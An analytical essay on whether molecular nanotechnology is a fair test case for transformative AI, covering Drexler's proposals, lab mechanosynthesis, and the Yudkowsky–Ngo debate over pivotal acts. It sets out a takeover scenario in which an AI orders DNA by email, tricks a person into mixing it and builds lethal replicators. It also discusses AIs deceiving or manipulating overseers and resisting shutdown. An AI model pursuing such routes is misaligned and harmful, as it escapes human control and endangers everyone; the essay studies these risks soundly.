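# Is molecular nanotechnology a fair test case for transformative AI?

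## What molecular nanotechnology is and what it is used to test

Molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed technology in which programmable molecular machines would build products with each atom in a chosen place. Nobody has built it, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could. The American engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea in two books, *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992), and it has since become a stock example in arguments about advanced AI. People use it as a test case for transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world on a large scale. They ask how a very capable AI might invent molecular nanotechnology, then draw conclusions about what transformative AI could do to the world or what it would have to be like.

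### How it would work

In ordinary chemistry, a chemist puts molecules in a flask, heats them, and lets them collide at random until enough have reacted in the right way. Mechanosynthesis instead makes chemical bonds by mechanically holding reactive molecules in position. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, compares ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of LEGO bricks and mechanosynthesis to placing each brick by hand. The attraction of controlling position is that it can keep molecules from touching, and so reacting with, the wrong neighbours.

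Laboratories can already do a little of this. The experiments use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally images a surface with a very sharp probe. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), researchers reversed this. They laid specially made molecules on flat silicon and used them to image the tip of the probe, then to pull hydrogen atoms off it. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) describes using the method to add carbon two atoms at a time, at four degrees above absolute zero. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, reports both adding carbon and removing silicon. All these experiments work with one or two atoms at a time and use an instrument vastly larger than its product.

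An assembler is a molecular machine that would do mechanosynthesis under the control of a program. In *Engines of Creation*, assemblers are tiny and move about. Drexler regards that picture as less certain than his later one, the nanofactory, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation (since renamed Coefficient Giving) that looked into the technology's risks. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler described the nanofactory as a programmable machine the size of a desktop or larger. It would take in simple molecules containing carbon, oxygen, nitrogen or silicon. Rows of nanoscale devices would guide the molecules together into small blocks, and larger devices would join the blocks. A data file would define the finished object, as with a 3D printer. Drexler said the machine would make what its programming language could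 specify, not any possible object.

A nanofactory would need trillions of these devices working together. Drexler estimated that one device could perform about 100 million reactions a second. A kilogram of carbon holds roughly 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single device adding one atom per reaction would need about 16 billion years to make a kilogram of diamond. *Nanosystems* proposes to assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. At Drexler's rate, that would take about fifty trillion devices.

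Nobody could make fifty trillion devices one by one, so the proposal relies on self-replication. A nanofactory could make the parts of a second nanofactory, and the pair could then make two more. *Nanosystems* also proposes production systems that double themselves in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, a gram of machinery would become a tonne in twenty doublings, or a little over two days, if there were enough raw material and power.

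"Self-replication" covers two different things. A nanofactory that copies itself could sit on a bench and depend on people to supply it. A free-living replicator would feed itself on sunlight and air, as algae do, and this is the kind that appears in stories about an AI taking over. Drexler holds that a free-living replicator could exist only if someone deliberately designed it.

Living cells already contain a programmable molecular machine, the ribosome. It reads a gene's instructions from a strand of messenger RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand specifies, so it can make a different protein from a different strand. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, describes the ribosome as the only programmable positional assembler at the nanoscale, with about 20,000 in a bacterium and one to ten million in a more complex cell. Ribosomes show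 that a molecular machine can build to instructions. But they work in water, on ready-made amino acids of ten to twenty-five atoms each, and produce chains that fold up under weak forces. Drexler's nanofactories would work dry and make hard solids such as diamond. Much of the dispute over whether anyone can build a nanofactory is about how strongly the ribosome supports the idea.

### The other nanotechnology

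Most of what is now called "nanotechnology" is not molecular nanotechnology. The word covers almost anything with working parts a few billionths of a metre across, including the fine mineral particles in some sunscreens. Those particles are a nanomaterial, a substance with useful properties that come from its fine structure. Manufacturers make nanomaterials in bulk, without choosing where each atom goes.

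Open Philanthropy's definition covers only programmable manufacture of objects large enough to see. That excludes carbon nanotubes, and also two technologies closer to Drexler's idea, the scanning tunnelling microscope and DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into a designed shape. The 2015 US federal budget had more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, while Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort towards atomically precise manufacturing. A thriving nanotechnology industry is therefore very little evidence that molecular nanotechnology is on its way.

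### Three terms from the AI debate

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky defined the term for Open Philanthropy in 2016, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*. Readers kept taking it to mean something smaller, so Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history. On those measures, the industrial revolution was a much larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars. Karnofsky allowed that an AI might be transformative while lacking many abilities that people have. Because the definition concerns only effects, it leaves open what sort of system would cause the change, and test cases are one way of trying to find out.

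A pivotal act is a single large action with an AI that would stop others from building an AI that destroys the world. LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, defines it more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It calls this definition "guarded" because people are tempted to stretch it to include their own projects. One of its examples is an AI that can output only machine-checked proofs, which are written in a formal language and verified step by step by a computer program. Such an AI might greatly advance mathematics, but it would not count because there is no obvious theorem whose proof would save the world. An example that does count is an AI that can build molecular nanotechnology but isn't allowed to model human minds in any detail. It makes a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000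 times normal speed. Each calendar day would then give them about 27 years to work on making AI safe, so they would no longer be in a race, though they might still fail.

Consequentialist planning, which is distinct from the moral theory of consequentialism, means choosing outputs by searching for ones the planner predicts will bring about a given outcome. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a traveller who goes to the airport only because it will help them get to Oxford. A chess program plans this way within the game, while people plan across domains. They might use a good move to win a tournament, the prize money to rent a car, and the car to fetch milk. Safety researchers care about this because an AI that plans across domains may find that resisting shutdown or deceiving its programmers helps with almost any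 outcome it is aiming at. However, a design can look purposeful without coming from a planner. Spiders' webs catch prey very well, but they were produced by natural selection, which doesn't forecast outcomes.

### Three jobs for one example

Molecular nanotechnology is sometimes used to illustrate how an AI could overpower people. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI much smarter than people, with a small head start, could probably find some technology that let it take over the planet, and offers self-replicating factories as an illustration of what that technology might be. Such an illustration has to be possible, or at least stand in for something equally strong that is, but it does not have to be typical. An extreme example may even serve best, because the point is how far beyond present technology an AI might go.

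People also bring up nanotechnology when they want to name a task for a safe AI. On LessWrong, the question is roughly which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if the AI did that act and not certain other things. The brain-scanning device is one candidate. Another is to have nanomachines destroy the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run, so that nobody can build a dangerous rival. The act must be big enough to change the situation, and an AI with restricted abilities must be able to carry it out. A technology can serve as a frightening example and still fail the second requirement.

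Nanotechnology is also used to test what kind of thinking an AI would need for a world-changing task. Shah (2022), summarizing a debate between the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports Yudkowsky's argument that an AI able to destroy the world, or to prevent its destruction, must be producing plans with enormous impact, and that such plans are consequentialist. If that is true for nanotechnology, it may be true for every other task on the same scale, and then no one could get the benefits of transformative AI without a system that plans in this worrying way. But this generalization works only if nanotechnology resembles those other tasks.

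These uses are easy to confuse because they all involve the same imagined machines. If Anyone Builds It uses nanotechnology to illustrate how people might lose to AI, and in the same passage guesses that inventing it is "mostly like a cognitive challenge", with a fairly short phase of experiment. The illustration could still be apt if that guess is wrong, provided some other technology would do as well. The guess could also be right about nanotechnology without being evidence about other problems, such as curing a disease.

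### What makes a test case representative

A heart transplant shows that medicine can save someone who would otherwise die within weeks, but it is a misleading example of what it takes to be a doctor. A school-leaver who pictured one might think that all doctors need steady hands and the stamina to stand at an operating table for hours, when most family doctors spend the day listening to patients describe their symptoms and a psychiatrist may never perform surgery.

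A test case is representative if it shares with the wider class of tasks the features on which the conclusion depends. A vivid case may lack those features. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Pivotal acts means something specific* suspected that vividness influences this debate, arguing that stories about nanobots that destroy GPUs appeal because they are "clear, and crisp", while the actual problem of reducing risk from AI is messy. The commenter also thought the clear problem was harder than the messy one it replaces.

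Six features are relevant to most conclusions people draw from nanotechnology, and they let us compare it with other tasks, such as proving theorems or finding drugs.

- Known feasibility is whether anyone knows that the task can be done at all. Inventors who wanted to fly could look at birds. If a task is impossible, there is no point in asking what kind of AI could do it.
- Leverage is how much a single success changes who can control what happens next. A new antibiotic might save millions of lives and leave every government and army where it was. A machine that copies itself and makes weapons to order would probably not.
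- Speed is the time between a first working version and its full effect on the world. It decides whether anybody else gets a chance to respond.
- Ease of checking is whether other people can confirm the result without trusting whoever produced it. A machine-checked proof is about as easy as this gets. Checkability is also part of what makes something a bounded task, meaning one with fixed inputs, a limited running time and an output that others can check in this way.
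- The need for physical experiment is how far the work depends on trying things out in the world, as opposed to thinking. A mathematician can often do without a laboratory, while a drug company needs patients. Where experiments are slow, an AI gains less from thinking fast, and the people who run the laboratory have more time to notice what it is doing.
- The need to model people is whether the task requires predicting or influencing human beings. An AI that does this well is better placed to manipulate its overseers, which is why the AI in LessWrong's brain-scanning example may build nanotechnology but may not model minds in detail. Winning an election would be a task at the other extreme.

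## How nanotechnology became the usual example

People discussed molecular nanotechnology alongside AI long before anyone asked whether it was a representative task. Drexler covered both in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. The chapter on "Thinking Machines" comes right after one on what assemblers could make, and a later chapter on dangers discusses what a government might do if it got both assemblers and advanced AI before its rivals.

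Drexler expected AI to help design nanotechnology. According to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded in the same year to promote his ideas, the book predicted that automated design systems, with or without anything like human intelligence, would make possible nanosystems too complex for human engineers. So AI already designed nanotechnology in the earliest version of the example, but a clever design tool might be enough. Yudkowsky later argued, by contrast, that work on this scale takes a consequentialist planner.

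Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the field of AI, wrote the foreword that Drexler reprinted in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006). In it, Minsky described nanotechnology as a way to advance AI, because once people could build with atoms, they could assemble trillions of tiny processors into intelligent machines.

### Drexler's readers

Several of the people who took Drexler seriously early on worked on AI. Minsky became an adviser to the Foresight Institute, and Drexler introduced the lecture that Minsky (1995) published as *Virtual Molecular Reality*. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1986) reviewed *Engines of Creation* for *Technology Review* in October of the year it came out. From the first conference on, people at Foresight Institute meetings regularly discussed whether nanotechnology or AI would arrive first.

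People also discussed the two ideas together on the Extropians mailing list, a 1990s forum for those who hoped technology would carry humans past their biological limits. Yudkowsky joined as a teenager. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced to the list an essay on how hard it would be to comprehend beings smarter than humans. He also gave readers an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity (the creation of such beings) as fast as possible.

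Ten days later, in *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in an interview with *Fortune*. He told this person that they knew the "materialist Utopia" side of the subject but not the "far more powerful" technologies for enhancing intelligence. He could assume that a stranger had heard of nanotechnology, but he still had to make the case for superhuman intelligence.

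The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom moved in the same circles. His 2002 paper on existential risks (threats to humanity's whole future) listed deliberate misuse of nanotechnology alongside badly programmed superintelligence.

### From rival danger to the AI's tool

At first Yudkowsky thought AI was in a race with nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) laid out how to build an AI that would redesign itself until it was smarter than people. He considered nanotechnology the technology "most likely to wipe out the human race", so the AI had to be built first. He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, because he thought 2010 was probably the deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not because he thought these were the most likely dates. The plan includes a section on what to do if nanotechnology comes first.

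Used this way, nanotechnology is a separate catastrophe that AI would rescue us from, rather than an example of what an AI could do or a task for one.

By 2008 that had changed. Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" came out in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom co-edited and that had a separate chapter on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky was now worried about AI itself, and nanotechnology had become the means by which an AI might get physical power. He wanted to show that an AI confined to a computer could acquire fast-working machinery without waiting for people to build it factories. The route he imagined goes roughly like this:

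1. The AI gets good enough at predicting how proteins fold to design proteins that work together as parts of a machine.
2. It emails the matching DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make molecules to order and post them.
3. It pays or tricks somebody into mixing what arrives.
4. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that can take instructions from outside, a little as a ribosome does.
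5. That machine builds a better one, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week after the AI solved the protein problem. He called the route circuitous and wrote of nanotechnology "or other" fast infrastructure, so even here nanotechnology was just one example of such infrastructure. The chapter also describes a hopeful version, in which a friendly AI with the same technology could solve more or less any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or thinking hard. But he included the five steps to illustrate how people could lose.

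Some people inside the community objected to the example too. In 2013 a LessWrong user called leplen complained that its physics was unproven. A year later the example reached its largest audience yet, when Bostrom reproduced Yudkowsky's scenario in a boxed section of *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's own takeover story, an AI also prepares in secret and then uses nanotechnology to strike. He was not strongly committed to the details. He listed technology research as one of six "superpowers", alongside others such as hacking and social manipulation, and he expected a superintelligence to devise a better plan than any he could write down.

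### A task to give an AI

The example gained another use in late 2021, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, published his dialogues with Ngo and others. In these dialogues, people might ask an AI to build nanomachines that melt the world's GPUs, and the argument is about what sort of mind could carry out the order. The 2008 scenario didn't require an answer to that question, because it assumed a very powerful AI and was about what that AI could do.

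Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" uses nanotechnology in all of these ways. The essay, which the institute (usually known as MIRI) hosts on its website, is a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone.

The second item retells the mail-order story. An AI gets onto the internet, orders molecules by email and persuades an unsuspecting person to mix them. This produces a "first-stage nanofactory", which builds machines that feed on sunlight and air, multiply, and kill everyone at about the same time. The steps have hardly changed since 2008, but by 2022 Yudkowsky was claiming more for them. He had once called the route imagined and circuitous, and he now called it his "lower-bound model", meaning that a powerful AI could do at least this well.

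He also criticizes earlier skeptics, who used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. He notes that this question has become less common since AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that in 2020 predicted many proteins' shapes from their sequences with close to experimental accuracy. He has a point, since an AI far short of superintelligence largely managed the step they had doubted. However, AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a given protein, while the scenario requires designing new proteins that assemble themselves into a working machine.

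In item six, Yudkowsky discusses the pivotal act, and his usual example is "burn all GPUs". He says he doesn't recommend this, because the nanomachines would have to hunt for chips in a complicated open environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align (give the right goals). He uses the example as a mild overestimate of the power the real task would need.

In item eleven, Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology as an example of a task an AI couldn't learn through repeated failure, because a million failed training runs would be too expensive. An AI that succeeded would have to be using abilities it learned on cheaper and safer problems. He concludes that its good behaviour would have to carry over too, and he doubts that it would.

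These three items in the essay mostly don't support each other, though a reader could easily think they do. Whether an AI could kill people with nanotechnology has little bearing on whether burning GPUs is a sensible measure of the help we need. Someone could also accept the second item while thinking that far more modest uses of AI would keep people safe.

By 2025 the example had become peripheral. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares left the detailed case for nanotechnology to the online supplement because they think their argument doesn't need it.

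### What Drexler and Kurzweil forecast

Molecular nanotechnology was falling behind schedule while it was becoming the usual example. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), a blog post about what went wrong, says Drexler predicted in *Engines of Creation* that molecular assemblers would exist in thirty years, or by 2016. MIT Technology Review gives the timeframe as "a few decades".

Drexler also wrote in *Wired* in 1993 that miniaturization trends pointed to molecular-sized devices around 2015, and that with them a million supercomputers of the day could fit in a pocket (the forecast is preserved in an Elon University database). The fastest supercomputer of mid-1993 did about 60 billion calculations a second on the standard test. A million of them together would have been faster than the fastest machine of 2015, which did about 34 million billion and filled a large hall.

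In 1994 he gave two estimates and called both conservative. According to the Foresight Institute, he advised people looking forward to the benefits to plan on twenty years, and people afraid of a competitor getting there first to plan on ten. It would be unfair to score these as predictions, because they are planning assumptions, and each errs on the side that is safer for the person using it. Still, the twenty years ended in 2014. In 2018, the Institute's James Lewis saw no sign that anyone was close and wondered whether the technology "always appears to be about 20 years in the future".

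Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, was more definite. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025, widespread use of nanotechnology-based manufacturing by the late 2020s, and superhuman AI in 2029. A year later, in his endorsement of the anniversary edition of Drexler's book, he wrote that its premises had been "confirmed" and that the road to cheap atom-by-atom manufacture was clear for the next couple of decades.

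The first of Kurzweil's dates has passed. Laboratories can add or remove an atom or two at a time, but nobody has built an assembler, and widespread use within the next three years looks extremely unlikely. He expected nanotechnology to arrive before AI, but his AI forecast has held up far better, and AI is now well ahead.

A technology can miss its predicted dates and still be possible, and how much the delay should worry us depends on its cause. Drexler blames politics. He says the scientists who ran American nanotechnology funding were embarrassed by popular stories about tiny robots eating the world and made molecular manufacturing a taboo subject for a decade. In *The slow road to digital matter*, the physicist Richard Jones is unconvinced. He argues that American funders had no power over the rest of the world, and that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a good way to make a career.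 He also asks why China hasn't built the technology if it is easy.

Jones notes that if politics caused the delay, a capable AI might make up the lost time quickly, but if Drexler took the wrong lessons from biology, it's less clear that AI would help. The same slow progress can therefore suggest that nanotechnology is valuable and only needs a good enough designer, or that it's a bad idea.

### Why this example?

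In the essay that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky says he uses nanotechnology as an example because people have analysed in some detail what it could do at a minimum, and that minimum is enough for his argument. On this explanation, nanotechnology became a popular example because it was the best-analysed powerful technology that nobody had yet built.

*Nanosystems* is one of the few books that can help someone describe a technology far beyond ours without just making it up. It is full of calculations, and Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he had held it to a more conservative standard of proof than *Engines of Creation*, with a narrower range of materials and products. Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky at length about AI, writes in *My Critique Of Drexler* that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong. A committee of the US National Research Council was more doubtful in 2006.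 According to Drexler, it found that features like error rates and speed of operation could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence".

But *Nanosystems* analyses nanofactories, while the takeover scenarios need free-living replicators, which are closer to the popular image of *Engines of Creation*. In 2006 Drexler called tiny self-replicating machines needlessly complex and inefficient. Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, published estimates in 2000 of how fast free-living replicators could spread, but these fall far short of a worked-out design. The detailed analysis therefore supports the example less directly than Yudkowsky suggested.

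The other explanation is that the example came from a shared reading list. If so, the same people should have been discussing nanotechnology before they needed an example, and they were. Yudkowsky was writing about it in 1996, and in 1999 he wanted to outrace it, years before he imagined an AI using it. Bostrom included it in his list of dangers in 2002, and Hanson calls Drexler one of his heroes.

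We'd also expect the example to be rarer among people who came to AI safety by another route. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper by machine-learning researchers, uses a robot that cleans an office to explain its problems. This is weak evidence, since the paper is about accidents with ordinary systems, and a technology that could conquer the world wouldn't have been relevant. But it fits with how people react to the nanotechnology example today. Those who never read Drexler often take it for science fiction, and some cite it as their reason for dismissing the whole argument about AI risk.

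I think nanotechnology entered the argument through the reading list and stayed partly because of the calculations. The same reading covered many other ideas, such as uploading human minds into computers, but none came with as much engineering detail about how a mind without a body might quickly gain physical power. That was a sensible reason to choose nanotechnology as an illustration in 2008, but it had no bearing on whether inventing nanotechnology is like curing a disease or designing a chip. People were already used to the example by the time they began drawing conclusions from it about those tasks too.

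## The view that nanotechnology is a fair test

People may use nanotechnology as a test case because it is familiar, but those who think it a fair test also have an argument. Much of it comes from two long sessions on the chat service Discord in September 2021, in which Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about how hard it would be to align an AI, with Soares moderating. Yudkowsky later asked anyone summarizing the conversation not to announce his main idea. He preferred that they report what he said and when, because what he argues depends on where the other person gets stuck.

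Neither man set the argument out in premises. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a version in that form, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, wrote *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), which has five premises and ends with AI killing everyone. The part about nanotechnology is narrower and goes roughly like this:

1. Once one group can build an AI that could destroy the world, others soon will, so somebody has to do something large enough to stop them.
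2. Nobody knows of anything on that scale that people could do without such an AI.
3. Engineering nanosystems takes about as much power as the act would.
4. An AI can engineer nanosystems with less understanding of people than it would need for alignment research, so this is a comparatively mild test.
5. To find a design that works, an AI has to search a vast space of possibilities for the few that achieve a result.
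6. An AI that can search that well in one subject can, by default, do it in others, including subjects its makers would like it to leave alone.

If all this is right, even one of the milder ways of saving the world requires an AI that could use its abilities against people, and any much safer AI would be too weak to help.

### Why somebody has to act

In 2021 Yudkowsky expected that, for between three months and two years, only a few groups would have AGI that they could scale up until it destroyed the world. After that, too many groups would have it for all of them to hold back. In the essay that MIRI hosts, he adds that an agreement among the big developers would only postpone the deadline, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide, weaker and weaker groups could build such AGI.

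Arbital's *Pivotal act* compares AI research to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. In this analogy, most good news, such as curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't change where the aces are in the deck.

This is a much stricter standard than transformative AI. An AI that cured most diseases and made everyone rich might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did without stopping anybody from building a dangerous rival. Nanotechnology is used here as an example of an act that would end the race, so the argument could be sound without showing that curing cancer takes a dangerous planner. Yudkowsky went a little further in 2021, when he said that profitable tasks in general worried him much more than proving theorems. Critics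 also object that choosing tasks by their power biases the sample.

Yudkowsky thought people couldn't end the race unaided because, if they could, they could do it now. Ngo suggested two ways AI might help. It could monitor every AGI project closely enough that the US and China could work together without each suspecting the other of racing in private, or it could produce evidence of the danger that would scare world leaders into holding AI back. Yudkowsky replied that any monitoring governments would actually agree to would fail once the know-how spread, and that the AI did so little in this plan that there was no reason to wait for it. He thought that scaring world leaders would take superhuman manipulation, and that this was about the worst thing to try to align.

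This is the least defended part of the case. Ngo thought that he and Yudkowsky knew more about minds than about geopolitics, and they mostly dropped the subject, though he complained that talk of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". When they returned to governments in their next session, Yudkowsky said he had no specific forecast, only a general doubt that politics would go better than it ever had before, and he mentioned Covid-19. That doubt is reasonable, but it isn't enough to support the premise. Governments that would never have accepted strict monitoring in 2021 might accept it after an AI had badly frightened them.

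### Melting the GPUs

Yudkowsky suggested, as a stand-in for the necessary act, building nanosystems that copy themselves in the open air and using them only to melt all GPUs. He chose this example because it takes about the right amount of power and is about as far outside the Overton window (the range of ideas that respectable politics will discuss) as he believed any sufficient act must be. He said then, and again in 2022, that it was not the easiest such act to align. He had a more alignable act in mind but didn't name it because it was also politically unacceptable. If melting GPUs outraged anyone, he could truthfully say that he didn't plan to do it.

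Because he hasn't said what the real act is, nobody else can examine what he is comparing nanosystems with, and outsiders have to take the comparison partly on trust. They can still ask whether melting every GPU would be enough, and it would certainly set AI developers back a long way. Bensinger reached a similar estimate in 2023 in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which treats the ability to build nanotechnology as roughly what an AI would need to halt the spread of AGI indefinitely.

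### The case from biology

Nanosystems are a useful test case only if they are possible and powerful. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from biology that they are both. Cells are full of working molecular machines, which shows that such machines are possible. They also treat biology as a lower bound on what nanosystems could do, because evolution is a limited design process and engineers can probably do much better.

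The existence proof rests on algae and ribosomes. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre across that copy themselves in under a day. Ribosomes make only proteins, but proteins can make other things, including bone from calcium and phosphorus. Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost certain that a genome could produce, directly or through intermediate stages, a tiny tool for placing individual atoms.

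The case for a lower bound rests largely on the strength of chemical bonds. According to the supplement, the bond between two carbon atoms in diamond has a strength of about half an attojoule (a billionth of a billionth of a joule). Bonds in iron are about as strong, and the sulphur links that harden fingernails have a strength of about 0.4 attojoules. A protein has strong bonds along its backbone, but the forces that keep it folded are at least ten times weaker, and possibly hundreds or thousands of times weaker. A machine with strong bonds throughout could therefore be far tougher than flesh. The bonds also have to be dense and regular. Wood has strong but sparse bonds, so engineers measure its strength in megapascals and diamond's in gigapascals, which are a thousand times larger.

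Evolution favored weak folding because a small mutation in a loosely folded protein often gives a slightly different protein that still works, while the same change in a rigid structure is less likely to give anything useful. Evolution is also unlikely to bring together parts that are useless separately. If a device needs five genes and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five. An arm for placing atoms does nothing until it is complete, so its absence in animals is little evidence of how hard it would be to build.

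Drexler's machines are also small compared with much of what cells contain. The supplement gives these approximate sizes:

| Machine or molecule | Atoms | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 800 | In the body |
| Manipulator arm, later design | 2,596 | On paper |
| Drexler's planetary gear | 3,500 | On paper |
| Haemoglobin | 10,000 | In the body |
| Ribosome | More than 100,000 | In every cell |
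| Motor of a bacterial flagellum (the tail it swims with) | More than 1,000,000 | In bacteria |

*Nanosystems* contains a rough sketch of such an arm that would have taken millions of atoms, so the later design was a large saving.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how much room there might be to improve on biology with an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed in 1998. It is a diamond or corundum pressure vessel, one micron wide. Freitas calculated that it could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, but designed it to hold only 1,000. Even at that pressure, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of real red cells, enough for someone to hold their breath for about four hours. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this exact design might fail, but argue that a great many designs would have to fail before we could conclude that blood is near the limit.

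All this is good evidence that very small machines can be powerful, and that evolution has not found the best ones. It is weaker evidence for a nanofactory, because nothing in nature builds diamond machinery atom by atom, and laboratories have managed only an atom or two at a time. The atom counts measure how simple a machine is to describe. According to the supplement itself, a flawless one-kilogram ball of diamond is easy to describe and much harder to make.

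Nanotechnology may not have to be made of diamond to be a useful measure of an AI's power. Something no tougher than algae would be formidable if it multiplied as fast as algae and did what an AI told it to.

### A comparatively mild test

Yudkowsky doesn't think he picked an especially frightening task when he chose nanotechnology. Ngo had suggested a different pivotal act, in which an AI makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky answered that this was more dangerous, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He hoped that if humanity survived at all, it would be by having a superintelligence work only on nanosystems, which he considered lethally dangerous, but less so than alignment research. He imagined that the first alignment method to work in practice would be 98% about keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics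 and 2% about having it think about one such topic without coming up with a strategy that kills us.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* has an earlier version of this idea. A behaviorist genie, the kind of AI in the brain-scanning example, is allowed to build nanotechnology but not to model minds in detail. It would be worse at manipulating its programmers and at improving itself, and less likely to simulate people so faithfully that the simulations could suffer. The entry lists this restriction as one of the few known that might make an AI safer and still leave it able to do something pivotal.

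A commenter under the entry objected that if an AI seems under control until it starts thinking about people, then something is deeply wrong and will probably cause trouble some other way. The commenter added that it would be shocking if developers gave up so much ability for the sake of safety.

Both objections are fair, but they weaken the case for the genie as a plan more than the case for nanotechnology as a test. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that the task be mild, even if it isn't safe. If an AI that only designs machines is already dangerous, one that also studies its overseers should be more dangerous.

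However, nanotechnology is less dangerous than alignment research only in that it requires less modelling of people. A self-replicating machine in the open air gives its makers very little chance to correct a mistake. People may misjudge an alignment proposal, as Yudkowsky expects they would, but they can read it slowly, argue about it and try it on a weak system first. Alignment research may therefore be more dangerous for the reason Yudkowsky gives, but it's not obviously more dangerous overall.

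### Searching for what works

Most arrangements of a few thousand atoms do nothing useful, so a designer of molecular machines must find one of the rare ones that do. In 2021 Yudkowsky described such problems in very general terms. One function turns inputs into results, another scores the results, and the task is to find an input with a high score. For a molecular gear, the input is the position of every atom, the result is how the gear behaves, and the score depends on whether it turns. For melting GPUs, the input is a whole plan and the result is what happens to the world.

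In his notes on the conversation, Soares argued that the danger lies in the plan itself, and would be there even if a random number generator had produced the plan. His example was a plan for founding a start-up that makes its founder rich nearly every time, whatever the competition does. To be that reliable, the plan would have to include ways of spotting rivals and responding to them, perhaps by working out their psychological weak points.

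Soares compared plans like this to lasers because all the parts push in the same direction. A clumsy plan works against itself, as when a trader swaps five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges. A laser aimed at a distant target also needs a way to refocus through fog and get around mirrors. People who try to switch an AI off or change its aim are similar obstacles, but the AI's makers want it to correct for every obstacle except these people. Yudkowsky liked the analogy.

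Bensinger made the same point with a thought experiment in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Suppose someone picked a plan at random from all those that would succeed in inventing fast computer emulations of human brains, then pressed a button to carry it out. Bensinger thinks this would very probably kill everyone, because success takes a lot of knowledge and technology that could also do a lot of damage, and a plan is more likely to succeed if it also seizes resources and removes anyone who might interfere.

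Nobody will choose a plan at random, but Bensinger argues that current machine learning comes closer to doing so than to producing the plans a civilization of brilliant humans would write. Someone could accept the thought experiment and reject this claim about machine learning.

Finding the gear is also a different task from finding the plan. A program could search arrangements of atoms for one that turns smoothly without representing any people, much as a chess program searches moves. Soares and Bensinger's point about lasers and buttons applies to plans that have to work in a world full of people. The argument is incomplete without a reason to think that an AI that can find the gear can also find the plan.

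### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky tried to supply that reason by telling Ngo that it would be very hard to build a system that drives red cars but could not, with a few changes, become very good at driving blue ones. Steering and braking don't depend on the paint, so a system trained on red cars also learns to drive blue ones. He likewise thinks that whatever makes an AI superhuman at nanosystems will be most of what it needs to be superhuman at other things, such as outwitting its operators.

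On September 5, he first argued that you can't make a red-car driver without the basic ability to drive blue cars. Three days later he granted that someone could do it in principle. He then made the better claim that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which developers train neural networks, would probably produce a driver of both colours before it produced a driver of only one. He also asked himself whether an AI could be good only at nanosystems and not superhuman at manipulating people, and answered, "Perhaps, but not by default".

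Yudkowsky's best evidence is our own species. He argues that natural selection rewarded chipping flint and scheming against other people, and that people with the same genes later built nuclear power plants. People have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". Bensinger points out in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that humans gained the ability to do all the sciences at once, though evolution selected for none of them. Yudkowsky also cited GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, because it had generalized further, with a simpler design, than even he had argued for in his debate with Hanson.

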